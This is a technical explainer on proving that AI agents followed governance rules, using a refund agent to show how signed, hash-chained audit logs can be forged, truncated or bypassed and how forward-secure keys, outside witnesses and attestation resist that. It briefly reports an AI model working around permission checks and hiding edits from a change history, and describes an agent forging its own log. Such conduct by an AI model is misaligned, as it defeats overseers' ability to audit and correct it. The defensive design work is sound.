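# Proofs of AI governance: records kept on the governed machine and hardware-rooted attestation

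## What a governance proof is and who has to believe it

AI agents are programs, usually built around a large language model, that use software tools to take actions such as sending messages, changing files and moving money. The companies that run them set rules on what they may do, and eventually someone outside the company wants evidence that the rules took effect. A governance proof is a signed record that serves as this evidence. It states that a program applied a rule, or that it authorised, blocked or carried out a particular action. Often the machine that runs the agent also makes, signs and stores these records, so whoever controls the machine may be able to falsify them.

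Hardware-rooted attestation is a partial remedy. A chip in the machine signs a statement about the software the machine loaded, using a key that stays inside the chip. Someone elsewhere can check this statement without trusting the machine's administrator, provided the chip is sound. But the statement covers only which programs were loaded, and much of the difficulty is in connecting that to the decision that a governance proof is about.

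Software for governance proofs is new. In April 2026, Microsoft announced its Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of open-source packages that check and log what agents do (Microsoft, 2026). By September, individuals had submitted at least two draft proposals for agent audit records to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. These drafts have no official status as standards.

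### The $900 refund

Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent handle complaints and issue refunds of up to $500 without approval. A customer wants $900 back, and the agent proposes to pay it. Before the proposal reaches the payment service, it passes through a policy engine, the program that allows or denies each action the agent proposes. The policy engine compares the amount with the limit and denies the refund. A recorder, which may be part of the policy engine or a separate program, then writes down the denial and signs the record. The agent and the machine it runs on make up the governed system, and the retailer is its operator.

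Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, itself still a draft, has a basic record format that fits the case. With invented values, the record of the denial might look like this:

| Field | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 2026-10-07T14:31:00Z | required |
| event_type | governance_decision | required |
| agent_id | refund-agent-01 | required |
| action | execute_tool:issue_refund | required |
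| decision | deny | required |
| reason | Amount 900 exceeds limit 500 | optional |
| latency_ms | 1.1 | optional |
| metadata | policy name, matched rule, order number, amount | optional |

The amount appears only in the optional fields. A record with just the five required fields would show that the policy engine denied a refund, but not whether the refund was over the limit. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, keeps even less. Its governance records contain no prompts, agent output or parameter values, according to its *Record reference*. That keeps customers' data out of the log, but an auditor could not tell a wrongly denied $90 refund from a rightly denied $900 one.

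A denial is a useful example because ordinary logs are weakest at recording denials. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026), one of the two IETF drafts, points out that most audit software writes a record when an action occurs. A blocked refund produces no action, so such software has nothing to record. The draft proposes recording each decision instead, and signing denials with the same care as approvals.

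Even then, the record doesn't show that the money stayed put unless the agent's only route to the payment service is through the policy engine, an arrangement that B calls fail-closed. In what B calls an advisory deployment, the payment service can act whatever the policy engine decides. It could pay out the $900, and the signed denial would still be an accurate record of the decision. Microsoft's toolkit has a related limit. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, its audit trail records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not what then happened in the outside world.

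### Who relies on the record

The retailer's own engineers are easier to satisfy than outsiders because they use the log to find faults, have access to the machine, and have little reason to deceive themselves.

The customer cares about one record. Perhaps the agent had already promised the $900, and the customer wants to know whether a rule stopped the payment or something broke. Disputes are harder to resolve when several companies' agents take part. The other IETF draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), describes a hypothetical user who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The request went from the user's agent to a booking agency's agent and then to an airline's. Without records that link the three, the user cannot show who made the mistake or who owes the refund.

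An auditor is more likely to ask whether the agent paid out more than $500 at any time during a whole year. An authentic record of one denial hardly helps answer that. The auditor needs all the records from that year, including any that embarrass the retailer.

A regulator may have to use the records against a company that contests them. Kühlewind and Birkholz mention two laws that require transactions to be attributable, authorised and open to audit: the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts and the EU's second Payment Services Directive. They want audit records stored separately from the agent, because an agent that records itself "cannot, by itself, deliver non-repudiation to a third party". Non-repudiation means that the party who produced the evidence cannot later plausibly disown it.

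### Keys, digests and protected hardware

A digest, or hash, is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Microsoft's specification prescribes the SHA-256 function, whose digests are 64 hexadecimal characters long whatever the size of the input. The same data always give the same digest, while changing 900 to 400 gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct two different records with the same digest. In a hash chain, the recorder computes each digest from the new record and the previous digest, so that h₂ = H(r₂, h₁), h₃ = H(r₃, h₂) and so on, where r is a record and H is the hash function. If someone changes only r₂, recomputing the chain from that record gives digests that no longer match the recorded h₂ or any recorded digest after it.

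However, computing these digests requires no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every digest in it. The new chain will look valid to anyone who did not keep a digest from before the change.

A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the signer gives out. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed exactly these data, but cannot use the public key to make signatures. A message authentication code (MAC) takes less computation and uses one secret key both to make the code and to check it. The sample program in Microsoft's *Audit and Compliance*, part of the toolkit's documentation, protects its log file with a MAC whose key is written in the program's own code. This will catch a change by someone who lacks the key, but it does little for the auditor. The auditor must get the key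 from the retailer to check the log, and then learns only that someone with the key, such as the retailer, wrote it.

So a signature is better evidence than a MAC for outsiders, but how much better depends on who can use the private key. The Unmitigated Risk blog essay *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* distinguishes a claim from an attestation. A web browser sends each site a line of text that may identify the device as an iPhone, but this is only a claim because any program can send the same text. An attestation is a signed statement from a system with a defined boundary around its signing key, and it is as strong as that boundary. By this standard, a refund record signed with a key in an ordinary file on the retailer's server is some evidence that a stranger didn't forge it, but little more than a claim that the retailer didn't.

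Anyone checking a governance proof has to assume that some component behaves correctly, and that component is called the root of trust. In hardware-rooted attestation, it is a chip, together with the manufacturer who made it and vouches for its key.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area for code and data that the processor protects. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes it as protected from the operating system, the software that manages virtual machines, and even the owner of the hardware. Products meet this design goal to different degrees. A TEE protects whatever code the operator loads, including a badly written policy engine.

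### Four questions to ask of any proof

1. Has anyone altered the record since the recorder wrote it?
2. Is any record missing?
3. Was the record true when the recorder wrote it?
4. Did the software that supposedly produced it really produce it?

Digests and signatures address alteration most directly, but they protect only the fields they cover. The longer record format in Microsoft's specification includes a digest that covers exactly nine fields. It omits five optional fields, including the identity of the person who approved the action and the policy version. Microsoft warns that a tamperer can change these five without affecting the digest, and plans to cover them in the next version. The digest also omits the fields for the policy decision and the matched rule. The word "deny" in the refund record is therefore protected only if the recorder repeats it in a covered field, such as the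 outcome field.

Records can go missing without an attacker. By default, the toolkit's event processor holds up to 1,024 events in its queue, and when the queue is full it discards the oldest to make room. It counts the discards, and it drops events so that logging never delays the agent. But a burst of activity could push the $900 denial out of the queue before it reaches storage. The same specification requires the system to record every governance-relevant action, and it is hard to see how the system could do that under heavy load without ever delaying the agent.

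Whether a record was true when it was written is separate from both. If the recorder writes "deny" while the payment goes through, the record is false, even if it is unaltered, correctly signed and part of a complete chain. According to B, a signature made at the time of the decision covers what the policy engine decided, while one made when somebody later retrieves the record covers only what the log contains by then. Otsuka and colleagues write that the records monitoring tools emit are "only as trustworthy as the execution environments that generate them".

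A signature identifies a key but doesn't show which software used it, and any program that can reach the key can sign. "Software" here includes the rules as well as the code. Microsoft notes that its policy evaluator allows every action by default if nobody has loaded any policies, so an auditor who confirms that the retailer ran the genuine policy engine still needs to know whether it ran with the $500 limit. Hardware-rooted attestation can help most directly with establishing which code and rules ran. It helps only indirectly with establishing whether the records are true, because correct software with correct rules is more likely to write true records.

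### Who might want to cheat

How hard the questions are to answer depends on who might falsify the record and what access they have. An intruder who breaks in over a network and gains administrator control can rewrite files, stop or replace programs, and use any key available to ordinary software on the machine, but cannot touch the hardware. Unmitigated Risk cites an old rule at Microsoft that if an attacker has access to your computer, it is no longer your computer. Most of what can go wrong with a locally stored record follows from that rule.

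The AI agent itself is another possible adversary. It starts with only the tools that the retailer gives it, and counts as an adversary here if it gains administrator control, say through a software flaw or careless permissions. In some layouts it would need less than administrator control. Microsoft (2026), in a May post whose example is a loan assistant, presents policy checks and chained audit that run "in the same process" as the agent. Microsoft describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware that provides no isolation at the operating system or hardware level. The policy engine, the credentials and the log therefore share the agent's trust boundary, so whoever takes over the process could skip the rules, copy the credentials and forge the log.

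The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, reported that an earlier version of the model had acted to keep unauthorised edits out of a change history. This shouldn't be read as typical. In September, Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5.1, worked around permission checks and similar safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and did so in the service of the user's task. Anthropic also reported that its monitoring found no long-horizon deception or evasion of oversight. The possibility of such behaviour matters more than its rate when designing an audit system, because the records exist for the rare case.

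Keeping the records on a separate machine helps protect them from both the intruder and the agent. Microsoft's specification recommends the single-process layout for development and testing, but for production with many agents it recommends a dedicated audit service that receives events from all of them. Someone who takes over the agent's machine would then have to break into a second machine to change records already sent, although they could still send false ones.

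This kind of distance gives very little protection against the operator, because the retailer owns the audit server as well. The operator has administrator control without breaking in. It usually has physical access too, so it can open the case, attach equipment or start the machine with different software. Unmitigated Risk describes the "evil maid" attack, in which somebody tampers with an unattended laptop. An operator can do the same to a server in its own building, without time pressure or the risk of an owner returning.

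Ordinary computer security treats the operator as the party to protect. When the operator is the party being governed, it has the most to gain from a false record. If the agent paid out more than the limit, or the retailer withheld refunds it owed and blamed a rule, the company facing the penalty would also hold the machine, the signing key and the only copy of the log. A proof that only the operator can forge is useful to the operator, but it gives the customer, the auditor and the regulator little more than the company's word.

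Kühlewind and Birkholz start by assuming that the agent is untrustworthy. They allow the agent's host process to act as recorder, but warn about collusion and say that an independent recorder or an outside log should counter it. They concede that their architecture does not solve the case in which the operators in every role collude. The retailer would find it somewhat harder to attack the hardware if it rented its machine from a cloud provider, because it would have administrator control but would need the provider's help to get physical access.

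## How a proof made and kept on the governed machine can be false

Suppose the retailer runs everything on one server: the agent, the policy engine, the recorder, the signing key and the log file. When the agent proposes the $900 refund, the policy engine denies it and passes the decision to the recorder with whatever details the record format has room for. The recorder writes these details in a fixed order and then computes the next digest in the hash chain:

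hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the new record, || means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. It signs hᵢ with the private key and adds the record, the digest and the signature to the file. Since hᵢ₋₁ already depends on every earlier record, the signature over hᵢ covers the whole history up to that point.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation service that keeps keys and policy away from the agent, also includes a sequence number in each digest. Its checking program can then distinguish between a gap in the numbers, a wrong link to the previous row, and a row that doesn't match its own digest.

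Someone who controls the server can interfere at any step by changing the policy engine's decision, the data it sends to the recorder, the entry the recorder writes, the data the key signs, or the file afterwards. Changing the file afterwards is the easiest to understand.

### Rebuilding a chain of three records

In this example, someone restarted the policy engine without loading its rules. The engine then allowed the $900 refund, and the payment service paid it. The retailer now wants the log to show a denial. The digests below are invented and shortened to four characters.

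| Record | Original content | Original digest | New content | New digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | allow, $120 | 7c1e | allow, $120 | 7c1e |
| 2 | allow, $900 | b204 | deny, $900 | e93d |
| 3 | allow, $60 | 51fa | allow, $60 | 08b7 |

If the retailer changes only the word "allow" in record 2, a verifier will notice, because the digest of 7c1e joined to the new record is e93d and the file contains b204. So the retailer replaces b204 with e93d. Record 3's digest depends on record 2's, so the retailer also replaces 51fa with 08b7. The old signatures don't match the new digests, so the retailer signs the new digests and leaves record 1 as it was. A verifier now finds every digest correct and every signature valid. In general, changing record k in a chain of n records takes n − k + 1 new digests and, if the recorder signs every digest, as many new signatures.

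Nothing in the file shows that the signatures are recent, because the recorder fills in the timestamps itself. Someone who had kept the digest 51fa would see that the log now ends differently, so the usual remedy is to give digests to an outsider in advance. The payment service's own books would also show $900 going out.

### Where the log sits, who can use the key, and where the facts come from

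Where a record is stored, who controls the signing key, and where the recorded facts come from are separate matters, and improving one can leave the others unchanged. Proposals to prevent false proofs often move only one of the three off the machine and treat the problem as solved.

If the retailer moves the records to an audit server but leaves the signing key on the agent's machine, an intruder on that machine can't alter records that have already arrived but can still sign false ones. The retailer also runs both machines, so they are in the same trust domain. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), an append-only log kept in the same trust domain "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model".

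Suppose the retailer moves only the key into a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and never releases the key. The intruder can no longer copy the key and keep forging records after losing access to the server. But the device signs the digests it receives and cannot check whether they represent real denials or invented ones. The administrator decides which programs may send it requests. To rebuild the three-record chain, the retailer would send the device two digests instead of reading a key from a file, and the chain would still pass verification.

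McCann (2026), in *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*, discusses a similar key, used to certify that pieces of agent software cannot act on the outside world by themselves. Anyone who obtains that key can certify any program. McCann recommends storing keys in hardware, replacing them regularly and using an isolated build system, and says these measures reduce the risk without eliminating it.

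The source of the facts is the easiest of these to overlook. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm promises that a person approves every external email its document agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address, and its log records that a user confirmed the message in the chat window. The firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, has no permission covering that email. The confirmation came from the agent's own interface, so protecting the log better would only secure what the agent reported. The equivalent at the retailer would be a record that a manager approved the $900, where the agent filled in the manager's name.

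### Missing records

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists both log tampering and gaps in the trace as threats to its audit layer. Gaps can be easier to produce. Anyone with permission to write to the file can remove record 3 from the three-record chain without the signing key, because the two remaining records still have correct digests and valid signatures.

Any chain that starts at the first record and stops early is itself a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening layer for AI agents, points out that a cut log therefore looks the same as a log that was always shorter. For this reason, its checking program accepts a record count and a latest digest kept elsewhere. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) notes that malicious activity appears in the later part of the log, which gives an intruder a particular reason to cut the end.

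Periodically recording the log's length protects only the records written before the latest recording. In the design in *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), records written since the latest authenticated checkpoint can disappear unnoticed, so the exposure is limited to one pass through the agent's loop. A crash can hide such a deletion, because a machine that loses power also loses records it had not yet written to disk. An attacker can delete the last minute of the log and then crash the machine, making the loss look like an ordinary failure. According to *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019), earlier researchers had shown that all secure logging systems existing at the time were vulnerable to this kind of attack.

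Restoring an old disk image removes records more thoroughly. If the retailer restores Monday's image on Wednesday, the log, record count and latest digest all return to their Monday state. They still match one another, and the recorder continues from Monday's last record. Detecting this requires a number that isn't rolled back with the disk. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for confidential virtual machines, ties stored values and log entries to a trusted counter. When it opens a log, it checks the counter values of the first and last entries and the number of entries, so it can detect old values and a cut log. An honest company that restores a backup after a disk failure will produce the same mismatch, so the mismatch shows that records are missing but not why.

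In all these cases, somebody removes a record after it is made, but some actions are never recorded. If the agent has its own credentials for the payment service, it can issue a refund directly, bypassing both the policy engine and the recorder. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) guarantees the integrity of the events its recorder receives and lists completeness as a non-goal.

Zhao proves that nothing done to the log itself can close this gap. Two versions of March show why. In the first, the retailer's agent never paid more than $500. The second is the same, except that the agent also paid one $900 refund and left it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log must give both the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and outside copies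 of the log's digests don't help, because a payment that was never logged changes neither.

Showing that the retailer broke its rules can be much easier than showing that it kept them, which is the purpose of this proof. One authenticated $900 payment is enough to show a violation if a complete, independently kept list of approvals contains none for it.

To support the claim, the auditor needs a complete payment record written by someone the retailer doesn't control, such as the payment provider. The auditor then compares that record with the log, looking for payments without log entries and log entries without payments. In another of Zhao's constructed cases, a signed and chained agent log passes every check and shows three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The comparison doesn't explain the fourth email. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have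 lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. In a small experiment from a preprint that Zhao cites, a hash chain over a self-kept log also flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.

### Records that were false from the start

An administrator can replace the policy engine with a version that sends every refund to the payment service but reports "deny" to the recorder whenever the amount is over $500. The log will then show full compliance. Each record can name the approved policy and the right version number, because these are only text. Each record will also have a valid signature from the genuine key.

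McCann's design reduces the amount of software that could produce a false proof. The programs that plan each step run in WebAssembly, a restricted format in which they can only return descriptions of actions. A gate rejects any program without a signed certificate, and an interpreter checks permissions before it carries out an action. But McCann has to assume that five components work correctly, including the gate and the interpreter. Someone who replaces the interpreter can skip the checks and still write the records. As a future improvement, McCann suggests adding digests of the runtime software to the signed records, but a replacement interpreter could report the original's digest unless something outside the interpreter measures the software.

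The same confusion can arise by accident. According to Microsoft, if a developer forgets to load the policy files into the company's toolkit, the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". The software is genuine and its records may be accurate, but the summary on the screen is misleading.

A record can also describe an action too poorly to be useful. An agent might issue the refund through a script, and a recorder that reads only the first word of the command would log that the agent ran "bash", a program for executing other commands. In tests reported in *CAVA* (Wang, 2026), rules based on the raw text or the first word caught none of the commands wrapped this way, whereas Wang's software, which unwraps a command before classifying it, caught them all. Wang built the test set and calls the scores regression evidence rather than a claim about all systems. Wang also notes that signatures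 show integrity and which action an approval belongs to, but a correctly attested action can still be a bad decision.

If the verifier runs on the governed machine, whoever controls that machine can avoid most of this work. They can make the verifier print "valid" every time, give it a different public key, or point it at a different file, and so falsify the answers to all four questions at once. An auditor should copy the log to another machine and check it there, with a public key obtained by a separate route. This avoids relying on a tampered verifier, but the rebuilt three-record chain would pass on the auditor's machine too.

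### Separating the jobs: Proof of Execution

A more careful design divides the work of proposing, approving, performing and recording an action among several components. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes such a design in detail, with four main components.

The planner is the AI agent, and it can only make proposals. The gateway, which acts as the policy engine, checks each proposal against a contract and signs an "allow" or a "deny". The contract states on whose behalf the agent is acting, what it may do, which version of the rules applies and for how long. Only the effector can make lasting changes, so in the refund example only it has credentials for the payment service. The recorder numbers, timestamps, chains and signs the events.

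A verifier can then run five main checks on the records:

- The run began with a signed approval under a valid contract.
- Every action with an effect points to a signed "allow" that covers it.
- No recorded effect follows from a denial.
- The chain, the signatures and the order of events are intact.
- The inputs needed to replay the run match their recorded digest.

These checks concern the records, but the retailer's customers and regulators care about what happened. To infer what happened from the records, Rhodes and Kang make seven assumptions. The two cryptographic ones are that nobody can forge a signature and that nobody can find two inputs with the same digest. The rest concern how the operator sets up and runs the system. The gateway and the recorder must both be sound and their signing keys safe (gateway integrity and recorder integrity). A record of every lasting change must be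 sealed before the change takes effect (trace completeness). The system must also declare every input a replay would depend on, and the recorder's clock must never run backwards.

From these they derive an upper limit on an attacker's chance of getting a false history past the verifier:

negligible cryptographic term + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The three ε terms are the probabilities that trace completeness, the declaration of inputs, and the clock fail. Rhodes and Kang don't estimate them, because they depend on how well the operator manages its credentials, software and clocks. Gateway and recorder integrity have no such terms. If either key is compromised, the limit doesn't apply.

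Rhodes and Kang's most useful result shows how an operator can support trace completeness. The payment service must accept only the effector's credentials, which the agent lacks, so the service refuses any direct call from the agent. Before each payment, the effector must send an event to the recorder and wait for a sealed acknowledgement. Every refund that goes out has therefore passed through the effector and has a record. This design makes the payment wait for the record, whereas Microsoft's event queue discards records to avoid delaying the agent.

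Because the record is written before the payment is made, a crash between the two can leave a record of a payment that never happened. The log may overstate what the agent did, but under these conditions it won't leave anything out. It may no longer be complete if even one payment credential leaks, or if an employee can log in to the payment service and issue refunds by hand. Credentials are also easy to lose track of. Microsoft's toolkit doesn't monitor which keys and tokens an agent holds, and Microsoft gives the example of an email token that stays active after the task that needed it has ended.

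Rhodes and Kang built a prototype and measured it on a single desktop-class machine. Their scheme increased the time for the smallest task from 4.1 to 6.8 ms, or about 66%, and the time for a batch of 50 parallel tasks from 61.2 to 63.9 ms, or 4.4%. The added time, 2.7 ms in both cases, is roughly constant, so the percentage depends mostly on how long the work takes without the scheme. A few milliseconds hardly matter for an agent that waits on a language model, since McCann estimates that each call takes between 100 ms and 10 seconds. Storage is also small, at about 1.1 KB for a compressed trace of eight events, although the saved inputs could multiply this by ten or a hundred.

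These figures don't include the delay added by putting the components on separate machines. Microsoft estimates 1–10 ms for a network round trip in its own distributed deployments, so separating the components could easily add more delay than Rhodes and Kang measured in total. When all four components run on one machine, the same administrator can take over all of them, even though they have different jobs.

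The prototype's verifier rejected every trace in tests of two classes of attack, simulated gateway bypass and altered, reordered or deleted events, with 10,000 trials for each class. Rhodes and Kang say this confirms the mechanism but doesn't establish security, since the tests left out attackers who can forge a signature or a seal. Their appendix describes a recorder that replaces an old event and makes a new seal for it. The chain check fails because the next event still contains the old digest. A recorder that also resealed all the later events would pass the check. At the prototype's sealing time of 0.8 ms per execution, rebuilding a history of a million executions would take about 13 minutes.

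### What lapses when someone controls the whole host

Rhodes and Kang list five guarantees. With full control of a machine that holds all four components, an attacker can defeat each of them:

| Guarantee | How control of the host defeats it |
|---|---|
| No action takes effect without approval | Pay with the effector's credentials, or sign an approval to order |
| Every action stays within its approved scope | Sign a wider scope and rebuild the records around it |
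| A denied action has no effect | Record "deny" and make the payment anyway |
| The history is unaltered | Replace a record and reseal everything after it |
| A replay gives the original result | Supply invented inputs that lead to the invented result |

The verifier could still report that all checks passed. The attacker uses the real keys and doesn't need to break a signature or a digest, so the cryptographic assumptions would still hold. A successful replay would show only that the invented records are consistent with one another.

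A break-in also weakens evidence against the operator. If the retailer can show that an intruder controlled the server, it can argue that the intruder wrote the record of an improper $900 payment. The same doubt applies to records from before the break-in unless someone outside had kept digests of them, since the intruder could have rebuilt those records too.

### What local proofs are good for

The same records can be strong evidence when the person who might alter them has less access. If a disk fault or a careless edit changes a record in the middle of the log, the chain shows where the damage begins. *BioFirewall* claims that its chain detects accidental corruption and tampering by people without special privileges, but not a rewrite by an administrator. If the chain also uses a secret key, a support worker who can edit the log file but cannot use the key could not change "allow" to "deny"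 without an honest verifier noticing, though they could still cut off the end of the log.

Local proofs can also limit what the agent does, as long as the agent runs without administrator rights and cannot reach the keys. A customer might hide instructions in a complaint that persuade the agent to propose a $5,000 refund. In Rhodes and Kang's design, the agent can make that proposal but cannot sign its own approval, pay the money or edit the record of the denial. This protection depends on the contract being correct, however. If someone at the retailer had set the limit to $5,000 by mistake, the refund would go through with a valid proof.

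## Protecting past proofs: evolving keys and copies held elsewhere

The retailer could rebuild its three-record chain because the key that had signed the old records was still on the server. If the server had destroyed each key immediately after using it, someone who took over later would not have found the keys needed to forge the old records. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) built a logging scheme on this idea.

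### A key that changes with every record

The scheme uses two machines. The untrusted machine, here the retailer's server, writes the log. The trusted machine stands somewhere safer and is in contact with the server only now and then. Before logging starts, the server picks a random key A₀ and sends it, encrypted, to the trusted machine. In slightly simplified form, the server then does the following for each record rⱼ:

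1. It computes the next digest in the hash chain, hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁ || rⱼ).
2. It computes a tag, zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, hⱼ), which is a message authentication code made with the current key.
3. It writes the record, the digest and the tag to the log.
4. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

Anyone who has Aⱼ can compute all the later keys, but nobody knows a feasible way to invert H and recover an earlier one. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every key and check every tag. In the full scheme, the server also encrypts each record with a key derived from Aⱼ, which keeps an intruder from reading old records.

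This example uses the same refunds of $120, $900 and $60, with a start-up message as entry 0. An intruder takes control of the server just after it processes the $900 refund.

| Record | Key for its tag | Where the key is at the break-in | Can the intruder forge the tag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: allow, $120 | A₁ = H(A₀) | erased from the server | no |
| 2: allow, $900 | A₂ = H(A₁) | erased from the server | no |
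| 3: allow, $60 (not yet written) | A₃ = H(A₂) | in the server's memory | yes |

If the intruder changes record 2 from "allow" to "deny", they can compute the new digest without any secret, but they need A₂ to compute the new tag, and the server has already replaced A₂. The trusted machine computes A₂ from A₀ and finds that the old tag doesn't match the new digest. The intruder can write anything in record 3, because A₃ is still on the server. Schneier and Kelsey note that an intruder who arrives before the server has replaced A₂ can also change record 2.

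The trusted machine must check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey let an auditor check a log by sending only its last digest and tag to the trusted machine. They reason that a correct tag on one digest covers everything before it. *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, by Ma and Tsudik, shows how this fails. The intruder changes record 2, recomputes h₂ and h₃, and uses A₃ to make a valid tag for h₃. The last tag passes, and only the tag on record 2 is wrong. The paper calls this a delayed detection attack because the trusted machine will find the bad tag once it has the whole log and checks each record.

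A log has forward integrity if someone who obtains the current key still cannot alter earlier records without detection. Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this property for audit logs.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing protects records written after the compromise, because the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. They also acknowledge that cryptography can't prevent deletion. It can make deletion detectable, but only if the server eventually communicates with the trusted machine.

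Governance proofs raise further difficulties because the operator, unlike an intruder, has had access to the server from the start. The scheme assumes that the server erases its keys, but the retailer's administrator could copy A₁ on the first day and rewrite any record months later. Schneier and Kelsey do list, among the uses of their scheme, a computer whose controller may want to "rewrite history". The scheme would stop a retailer that first thought of cheating after the $900 refund, but not one that had kept the keys in case they became useful. An old memory snapshot might also preserve a key unintentionally.

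The other difficulty is that anyone who has A₀ can compute every key and forge every tag. If the retailer also runs the trusted machine, the tags give an outsider no reason to trust the log. If the auditor runs it, the auditor can rely on the log but would find it harder to persuade a court, since the auditor could have forged the tags too. Ma and Tsudik describe a version with public-key signatures in which the signing key still evolves and anyone with the public key can check the log.

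### Cutting off the end

The intruder might delete record 2 instead of changing it. The remaining entries, 0 and 1, still have correct digests and tags. The intruder can't write a replacement for record 2 without A₂, so the log must end at record 1. But refunds arrive irregularly, so an hour without new entries isn't evidence of deletion. Ma and Tsudik point out that the trusted machine can detect the loss only if it has the log's expected length.

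Schneier and Kelsey's scheme protects finished logs from being shortened. The server ends each log with a closing record and then erases the last key. Anyone who shortened the log would have to write a new closing record at an earlier position, using a key that the server has already erased. The end of a log that is still open has no such protection.

Ma and Tsudik close this gap by merging the tags. After each record, the server combines the new tag with a running total and erases the separate tags. One simple way to combine them is XOR, a bit-by-bit operation in which adding the same tag twice removes it again. After two refunds the server holds only

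T₂ = MAC(A₁, r₁) ⊕ MAC(A₂, r₂)

To pass off record 1 as the whole log, the intruder needs MAC(A₁, r₁) by itself. The server has erased both that tag and A₂, the key that would let the intruder subtract the second tag from the total. The drawback is that if one record in 10,000 is wrong, the check on the total fails without showing which one.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* presents Nitro, a system that records operating-system calls rather than agents' decisions. It targets an attacker who breaks in, gains administrator control and then tries to remove the log entries that show how. Very little time passes between the creation of those entries and the attacker gaining full control. Earlier research had shown that an attacker can gain control before the entries are protected if the logger queues them for later processing. Nitro therefore makes each entry's tag immediately, inside the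 operating system's kernel. It does this using eBPF, a facility that runs small, pre-checked programs in the kernel without recompiling it.

After each entry, Nitro uses its secret state to derive a new state, a new key and, when needed, a one-time mask. It keeps a running XOR total in memory and occasionally saves a copy to the log, encrypted with the mask so that an attacker can't recover old totals. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unencrypted, so an attacker could delete the recent entries, put back an old tag that matched what was left, and pass the check every time. Nitro's saved copies also let an auditor find the last saved point at which the log was still intact.

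Nitro gives each processor core its own key, state and running total, so cores don't have to wait for one another. On the 36-core test machine, the keys and states took up about 1.2 KB, compared with 3.2 MB of secret keys for KennyLoggings. QuickLog2, the fastest earlier system of this kind, added between 15.9% and 895.1% to the processor time the workload used without logging. Nitro improved on existing loggers by a factor of 10 to 25 under stress tests and 2 to 10 on more realistic workloads. In the stress tests, QuickLog2 also lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%.

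A refund agent produces far fewer records than a stress test, so it probably doesn't need Nitro's speed. The design of Nitro's tags is more relevant. A variant, Nitro-R, saves more time by dropping repeated entries, but the paper recommends plain Nitro for financial platforms. This seems right, since an auditor would want to see a refund issued twice within a second.

Crashes complicate all of these defences because a verifier has to accept some missing entries after a genuine crash. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* considers an insider who can read the log file after every entry, deletes the latest entries and then crashes the machine. The paper's defence adds a second key that changes at random intervals, which limits the insider's chance of restoring the log to an earlier state unnoticed. Both keys must be kept in a small protected memory that the insider can't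 read until the machine is compromised. The paper argues that without an assumption like this, a verifier who has only the starting secret cannot detect the attack.

### A second machine and write-once media

Schneier and Kelsey say their scheme is unnecessary if the server has a fast and reliable connection to the trusted machine, because the server can then send each record as soon as it writes it. For a poorer connection, they suggest choosing how often to send records based on how often the operator expects a break-in.

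The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists such a copy as control AU-9(2) in its catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). As reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AU-9(2) Store On Separate Physical Systems Or Components*, the control requires an organisation to store its audit records, at a frequency it chooses, "in a repository that is part of a physically different system or system component" from the one under audit. The stated purpose is to keep a compromise of the audited system from also compromising the records.

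FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires records to be copied "at least weekly" at its High level, according to Cloudaware's *AU-9(2) Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components (H)*. A retailer that copied its records only once a week could have up to a week of refunds with no outside copy. Another control, in Cloudaware's *AU-9(7) Protection of Audit Information*, puts the copy on a machine with a different operating system, which makes it less likely that one software flaw exposes both machines. Neither control's wording requires the machines to have different owners, so an organisation could meet both controls with two servers in the same room, run by one administrator.

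Write-once storage makes it harder even for that administrator to alter a copy. According to myctrl.tools, recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs count as write-once media under NIST's control, but tape cartridges and USB drives don't, because their write protection is only a switch. Schneier and Kelsey name recordable discs and paper printouts as ways to prevent deletion, and mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

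The owner of a write-once disc can burn a second one with a different history and throw the first away. Write-once storage therefore protects records well from an intruder who reaches the retailer over the network, but much less well from the retailer itself, unless someone else keeps the discs.

### A witness outside the company

A signed statement of the log's length and latest digest is enough to expose most later changes, so the outside witness doesn't need the records themselves. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) defines such a statement for AI governance records. The witness signs the log's identity, the number of records, the latest record's sequence number and digest, and the time.

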